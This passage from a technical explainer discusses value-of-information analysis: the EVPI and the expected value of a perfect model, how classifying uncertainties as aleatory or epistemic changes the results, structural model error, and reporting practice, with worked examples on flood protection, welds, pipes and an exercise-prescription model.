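4. Fit the utility of each option against $Z$, and calculate the information value of $Z$ as for any other input.

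By a rough calculation, the value of the records quickly approaches €336,000 as $n$ grows. The variance of $M$ is 1 before any records, and each record carries about as much information as the decision-maker had at the start, so the variance after $n$ records is about $1/(1+n)$. Ten records remove about nine-tenths of the variance and are worth about €290,000, or 32% of the EVPM, compared with 36.5% for knowing $M$ exactly. All further records together could add only about €45,000.

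In the example, $S$ is the highest load over the whole period that the analysis covers, so if that period is 50 years, collecting the ten records would take 500 years. Ten yearly maxima would do equally well if the years are independent and the spread of the distribution is known, because the centre of the yearly distribution then differs from $M$ by a known amount (the logarithm of the number of years). A river gauge that already has ten years of data could supply these maxima before the decision.

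A study's share of the value of perfect information can be much smaller than the share of the variance it removes. In the go-or-no-go example, where the expected payoff is 1, a study that removes half of the variance of $\theta_1$ is worth about 0.015, a quarter of the 0.059 for learning $\theta_1$ exactly. Halving the 0.059 would give about twice the study's actual value.

### What to report

Health economists have a reporting standard for value-of-information analyses, the CHEERS-VOI checklist. According to Kunst, in *Standardised reporting of economic evaluations*, it takes the 28 items of an existing checklist for economic evaluations, modifies seven and adds six. The modified items include the discount rate and the time horizon. The new ones cover the estimation method, the evidence base, the parameters of interest, the design of the proposed study, how the analyst generates its data,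 and its cost. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards Value of Information (CHEERS VOI)* reports that the checklist's developers drew up 26 candidate items from the literature, which experts rated in three rounds before a two-day meeting.

*Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* applies the checklist to the three published analyses that its search found. One compares two treatments for leukaemia in Irish children, with about six patients a year. It gives an EVPI of €314,455, which rises to €1,149,810 in a sensitivity analysis of the treatment's purchase cost. Any fraction of that EVPI would be hard to interpret without knowing the purchase cost used to calculate the EVPI.

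None of the six new items asks which uncertainties the analyst has treated as irreducible, and a fraction of the EVPM depends on that. For an engineering or environmental study, a workable list is:

1. The decision and the utility: the options, their prices, the time horizon, the discount rate, the decision-maker's attitude to risk, and the date by which someone must choose.
2. The information value of each input in the units of the utility, with its sampling error. If the unit is money, the report should say whether the amount is per person, per year or for the whole decision.
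3. The benchmark, with its name and its amount in the same units. If the benchmark is zero, or too small to distinguish from noise, the report should say so and leave out the fractions.
4. The inputs held irreducible. If the load on the component is a future storm, for example, the EVPM is about 560,000 instead of 733,000, and the fraction for the resistance rises from 48% to 62%.
5. Group values for any inputs that one study would reveal together.
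6. For each study that someone might actually commission, its expected value and its price.

For the component, if the load comes from a future storm, an entry might read: "We can keep the component or replace it for 1 million. Failure would cost 100 million. We treat the load as irreducible. Learning the other three inputs exactly would be worth about 560,000. Measuring the component's strength perfectly would be worth about 401,000, or 72% of the 560,000, before subtracting the cost of the test."

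## When the sorting or the model itself is in doubt

Moving the component's load from the epistemic list to the aleatory list lowers the benchmark from 733,000 to 560,000, but the information value of the resistance stays at 349,000. An information value depends only on the utility and the joint distribution of the inputs, and reclassifying an input changes neither.

### Moving an input to the other list

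In the example with three protection systems, the EVPM depends heavily on how the resistances are classified. The figure of €920,000 assumes that tests could reveal the three resistances before anyone buys a system. If nobody has built the systems yet, and their resistance will depend on materials and workmanship, like the strength of a concrete column before casting, then the resistances are aleatory. A perfect model would reveal only the centre of the load, $M$, and the failure cost, $C_F$. By a rough calculation from the formulas in the example, learning both is worth about €390,000.

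| Input | Information value (€) | Share of EVPM, resistances testable | Share of EVPM, resistances random |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 459,000 | 49.8% | – |
| $M$ | 336,000 | 36.5% | 86% |
| $R_2$ | 81,000 | 8.8% | – |
| $C_F$ | 2,000 | 0.3% | less than 1% |
| EVPM | | 920,000 | 390,000 |

Research into the load would now achieve nearly all of what research could achieve, up from about a third, but a decision-maker should still pay no more than €336,000 for it. The dashes mark inputs that a perfect model would no longer reveal.

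The failure cost adds about €50,000 to the joint value, although it is worth only €2,000 on its own. If $M$ is 7, Systems 1 and 2 are almost tied, and the failure cost determines which is better. System 1 is then better by about €0.7 million if $C_F$ is €20 million, and System 2 by about €0.6 million if it is €40 million.

If an input is taken off the epistemic list, the EVPM falls or stays the same, because the proof that ordered the benchmarks shows that learning a smaller set of inputs can't be worth more. The fractions for the remaining inputs therefore rise or stay the same. Across all possible sortings, the fraction for $M$ is lowest, at 15%, if even the load itself counts as learnable, because the EVPM is then the EVPI. It is highest, at 100%, if $M$ is the only epistemic input.

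An analyst could also split each resistance into an average for the design, which tests on earlier installations might reveal, and a random part due to workmanship. The EVPM would then lie between €390,000 and €920,000. This is probably the most realistic sorting, but it requires estimating how much of the variation comes from each source.

### Eight classifications of one weld

Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) tried different ways of sorting the uncertainties in a much larger model into reducible and irreducible. Their nuclear safety study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, modelled a weld joining two kinds of steel in reactor piping. Hot water under pressure can start a crack in the weld, which then grows through the wall. The output was the pressure at which the weld would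 fail after 60 years.

They classified the inputs in eight ways. One classification made all the main inputs aleatory, and another made them all epistemic. Five others made only a few epistemic, such as the residual stress, which is the stress that welding leaves in the metal. The eighth kept the residual stress and the strength of the metal aleatory but made the parameters of their distributions uncertain. It also lowered the average residual stress from about 330 to 300 megapascals (MPa), so only the first seven differ solely in how they classify the inputs. For each classification, they drew 3,000 sets of epistemic values and, for each of those, 3,000 sets of aleatory values, which gave nine million failure pressures.

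With all nine million pressures pooled, the distributions were virtually identical. In the seven pure re-sortings, a crack started within 60 years in 96.17% to 96.26% of the runs. About 17% of the failure pressures were zero because the crack had gone through the wall.

The results diverged when Unwin and colleagues averaged over the aleatory inputs first. Each set of epistemic values then gives one mean failure pressure, and a cautious engineer might rely on the value that this mean has a 95% probability of exceeding. That value differed by more than 30 MPa between classifications, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 MPa. The distributions of the mean fell into two groups, depending mainly on whether the residual stress counted as aleatory. One combination of low percentiles varied less between classifications, but the researchers did not consider it robust either.

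In the go-or-no-go example, the payoff has a 38% chance of being negative whatever the labels are, but the cautious figure depends on them. The *average* payoff has a 95% chance of exceeding −0.64 if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are both epistemic, and a 95% chance of exceeding 0.26 if only $\theta_2$ is. Someone who must be 95% sure that the average is positive would reject the project in the first case and accept it in the second.

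Unwin and colleagues conclude that findings that separate the two kinds of uncertainty are generally unlikely to be robust when analysts relabel the inputs. The EVPM is one such finding, since it also starts from averages over the aleatory inputs. But they did not model a decision or assign costs to failure, so the study can't show how much an EVPM would have changed. If every one of those averages favoured keeping the weld, the EVPM would be zero under all eight classifications. The 30 MPa may also overstate what a real disagreement between engineers would produce. One of the classifications treated only two exponents in the equations as epistemic, which would be hard to defend as a description of what research can reveal.

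Residual stress is the input whose label is worth debating. Engineers may be able to measure it in one existing weld, but for a decision about all welds of this type, most of its uncertainty is variation from weld to weld.

### Two loops around a leaking pipe

*On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) warns that readers can easily misinterpret the results of two-loop simulations, especially the upper and lower bounds on a probability. Jyrkama and Pandey (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, make the same argument with a pipe whose wall is 40 millimetres thick. A crack starts after a random time, 429 months on average, and then grows at a random rate of about 5 millimetres a month, so it takes about eight months to get through the wall. The probability of a leak within 400 months is about 42%.

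Jyrkama and Pandey ran the simulation twice, with a different input in the outer loop each time. With the starting time in the outer loop, each outer draw fixes the month the crack starts, so a leak within 400 months is almost certain or almost impossible, and the bounds on its probability run from 0% to 100%. With the growth rate in the outer loop, the bounds at 400 months are about 41% and 42%. The mean is the same in both runs, apart from sampling error.

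They argue that neither pair of bounds measures confidence in the 42%. If the distributions of the starting time and the growth rate are known exactly, the probability of a leak is a fixed number, and only sampling error makes the estimate uncertain. The bounds show how sensitive the answer is to whichever input is in the outer loop. Bounds on the probability make sense when the parameters of the distributions are uncertain, because the probability is then uncertain too. University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* makes this a rule by putting basic quantities in the inner loop and the uncertain parameters of their distributions in the outer one.

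The same mistake can be expensive when the two loops are used to calculate an EVPM. Suppose a leak within 400 months costs 100, and replacing the pipe now costs 50 and prevents the leak. Leaving the pipe alone has an expected cost of 42, so it is the best decision now.

| Input in the outer loop | Probability of a leak, given that input | EVPM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time of the crack | Almost 0% or almost 100% | About 21 |
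| Growth rate | Never above 44% | 0 |

In the first row, the simulated perfect model predicts almost every leak, and replacing the pipe saves 50 in each of those cases. No study could predict so many leaks if the crack has not started. In the second row, no growth rate makes replacement worthwhile.

Jyrkama and Pandey also treat the shape parameter of the starting time's distribution as uncertain, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. More data on cracks could reveal this parameter, but replacement would be worthwhile only if it were below about 1.8. The probability of that is less than 1%, so the EVPM is close to zero. An analyst who put the starting time in the outer loop would instead report a benchmark of 21 for the same research.

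The Waterloo rule is a safe default, but it is too strict for a decision about one existing object. If nobody had measured the thickness of this pipe's wall, it would be a basic quantity that an inspector could measure next week, so for that decision it would belong in the outer loop. The spread of the leak probability across possible thicknesses would still not be a confidence interval, but the value of an inspection depends on that spread.

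### A perfect version of a particular model

A "perfect model" is perfect only within the model the analyst has written down. If a more detailed model explains part of what used to count as noise, the EVPM can rise even though nobody has learned anything about the decision.

A simple model for predicting earthquake shaking, for example, might use little more than the earthquake's magnitude and its distance from the site, and treat the remaining scatter in the records as chance. Douglas (2017), in *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction*, uses an animated slide to illustrate how this variability becomes epistemic uncertainty as the procedures get more sophisticated. The soil under a building, for instance, affects the shaking in every earthquake. Adding a soil term to the model changes that effect from part of the scatter to an unknown that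 engineers can measure.

This changes the benchmark in the go-or-no-go example. Suppose a finer model attributes 3 of the 9 units of noise variance to a fixed property of the project that a survey could reveal.

| | Original model | Finer model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance that research could remove | 1 | 4 |
| EVPM | 0.083 | 0.396 |
| EVPI | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Value of learning $\theta_1$ | 0.059 | 0.059 |
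| $\theta_1$, share of EVPM | 71% | 15% |

The payoff distribution and the best decision are the same in both columns. The original analyst would have reported that studying $\theta_1$ achieves most of what research can achieve, although a survey of the overlooked property would have been worth far more. A small EVPM can therefore mean either that the decision is settled or that the model is crude, and a large fraction of a crude model's EVPM is easier to achieve because the total is small.

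A finer model usually changes the forecasts as well, which changes the information values. The table keeps everything else fixed to isolate the effect of the labels.

### Errors that no input describes

So far, every uncertainty has been part of the model and labelled either reducible or irreducible. Structural error is the difference between the truth and what the model would predict if all its inputs had their true values. Smyl (2025) reviews methods for dealing with it and lists missing physics, idealisations and numerical approximation among its causes.

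In the example with three protection systems, damage occurs only if the load exceeds the resistance. A real flood defence might let water seep through well before that, but the model has no input for seepage. Someone who knew all five epistemic inputs exactly would still predict no damage from a flood below the resistance. The EVPM of €920,000 therefore does not measure the value of learning about seepage, and the information values are also calculated from a damage forecast that leaves it out.

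One remedy is to compare the model's output with observations and add a correction for the difference. Health economists rarely can, because nobody has observed the total costs and health effects of each option. Strong (2012), in *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models*, therefore puts the corrections inside the model, where it is easier to judge how wrong a step could be:

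1. Break the model into small steps, each of which calculates one intermediate quantity.
2. Ask of each step whether it would give the true answer if its inputs were true.
3. Where it might not, add an error term $\delta_j$ to the result of that step.
4. Give every error term a probability distribution, and check that the resulting uncertainty about the final output is plausible.
5. Calculate how much each error term matters, as for any other input.

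The error terms are fixed but unknown, so they belong on the epistemic list. If $\delta$ stands for all of them together, their joint information value is

$$V_\delta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(X,\delta,a)\mid\delta]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(X,\delta,a)].$$

Strong interprets $V_\delta$ as an upper limit on the expected value of improving the model, and therefore on what anyone should spend to improve it.

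### The exercise model

Strong's first case study is a simplified version of a model by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service. *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (Strong, Oakley and Chilcott, 2012) also presents this case study. The decision is whether doctors should prescribe exercise to inactive patients. The model has 24 uncertain inputs, predicts the effect on heart disease, stroke and diabetes, and values a year in full health at £20,000.

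Several steps in the model could be wrong even with perfect inputs. For example, it assumes that the three diseases occur independently, that having two of them costs the sum of their separate costs, and that exercise affects no other disease. Strong added 48 error terms, each with a mean of zero and, in most cases, a standard deviation of 5% of the quantity it corrects.

The most important error terms were those for the proportion of people in each health state. Strong traced the problem to the assumption that the share of people who keep up their exercise stays constant over time. In a revised model, only about half of those exercising in one year continue into the next, and the full health benefit takes four years to build up.

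| Version of the model | Net benefit per person | 95% interval | Probability that prescribing is cost-effective | EVPM per person (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% | £45 |
| With 48 error terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% | £135 |
| Revised | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% | £50 |

The last column applies the normal formula from the go-or-no-go example to Strong's means and intervals. It is least reliable for the revised model, whose results are skewed.

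Counting structural error triples the EVPM. An analyst who divided by the original £45 would get a fraction about three times too high for every input, even if the input's information value stayed the same. The error terms all had a mean of zero, so they widened the interval without moving its centre. They showed where the model was weak, but could not show that revising it would reduce the net benefit by more than two-thirds. The revised model's narrow interval suggests that Strong ran it without error terms, so its £50 probably leaves out whatever structural error remains.

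The revision also added uncertain inputs, the shares of people who continue exercising from one year to the next. Strong describes this as transferring uncertainty from the model's structure to its inputs. The uncertainty may be no smaller afterwards, but researchers can estimate those shares with a follow-up survey, which they can't do for an error term.

### How far to trust the value of improving a model

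By the same rough method, the 48 error terms in the exercise model are jointly worth about £95 per person, compared with £45 for all the ordinary inputs. For 10,000 patients, that would justify spending up to £950,000 on a better model. The figure depends heavily on the 5%, which Strong chose by informal judgement. Halving every error term's standard deviation lowers the joint value to about £20, and doubling it raises the value to about £280. The ranking of the terms is much more stable. Strong halved and doubled the percentage for different groups of error terms, in 81 combinations, and the same terms ranked highest each time.

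Strong also seems to have drawn the errors in the health-state proportions separately for the two options. A mistake about how common strokes are would normally affect patients with and without the prescription in much the same way, so it would largely cancel in the comparison. If the errors were drawn separately, £95 is probably too high.

In a later paper, *When is a model good enough?*, Strong and Oakley (2014) call the joint value only "loosely" an upper bound. One reason for caution is that the joint value assumes the decision-maker learns the error terms and nothing else. Suppose the go-or-no-go payoff contains an error term with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Learning that term alone is worth 0.025, learning $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ alone is worth 0.083, and learning all three is worth 0.143. Correcting the model is therefore worth 0.060 to someone who is going to study the inputs anyway,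 which is more than twice the supposed limit of 0.025.

No method covers errors that nobody has thought of. Goldstein and Vernon separate the structural error that modellers can assess by experimenting on the model from the error that such experiments cannot assess. Strong's terms can cover some of the second kind, such as the error from diseases that the exercise model omits, but only if someone suspects the omission and guesses its size.

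### Reporting results when the labels are uncertain

The first precaution is to lead with the information values in their own units, because they do not change when an analyst moves an input between the reducible and irreducible lists.

The second is to calculate the EVPM under each sorting that someone involved would seriously defend. With the regression method, this only requires refitting the curves for a different group of inputs. Relabeling one disputed input at a time makes sense because the weld study suggests that one or two labels may account for most of the difference. Sortings that no study could match, such as one that treats the starting time of a future crack as learnable, should be left out.

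For the protection systems, the result could be reported as "Learning the centre of the load exactly would be worth €336,000, which is 36.5% of what research could achieve if tests can reveal each system's resistance before purchase, and about 86% if they can't." The reader can then see that the percentage depends on whether such tests are possible, which a call to the manufacturers might settle.

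The analyst should report structural error on its own line. If the analysis includes added error terms, the analyst should give their joint value and the assumed size of the errors, preferably with results for errors half and twice as large. If not, the analyst should name the most doubtful steps in the model and state that the EVPM leaves them out. In a flood study that ignores seepage, an engineer who knows the dikes may consider that omission more important than any input on the list.
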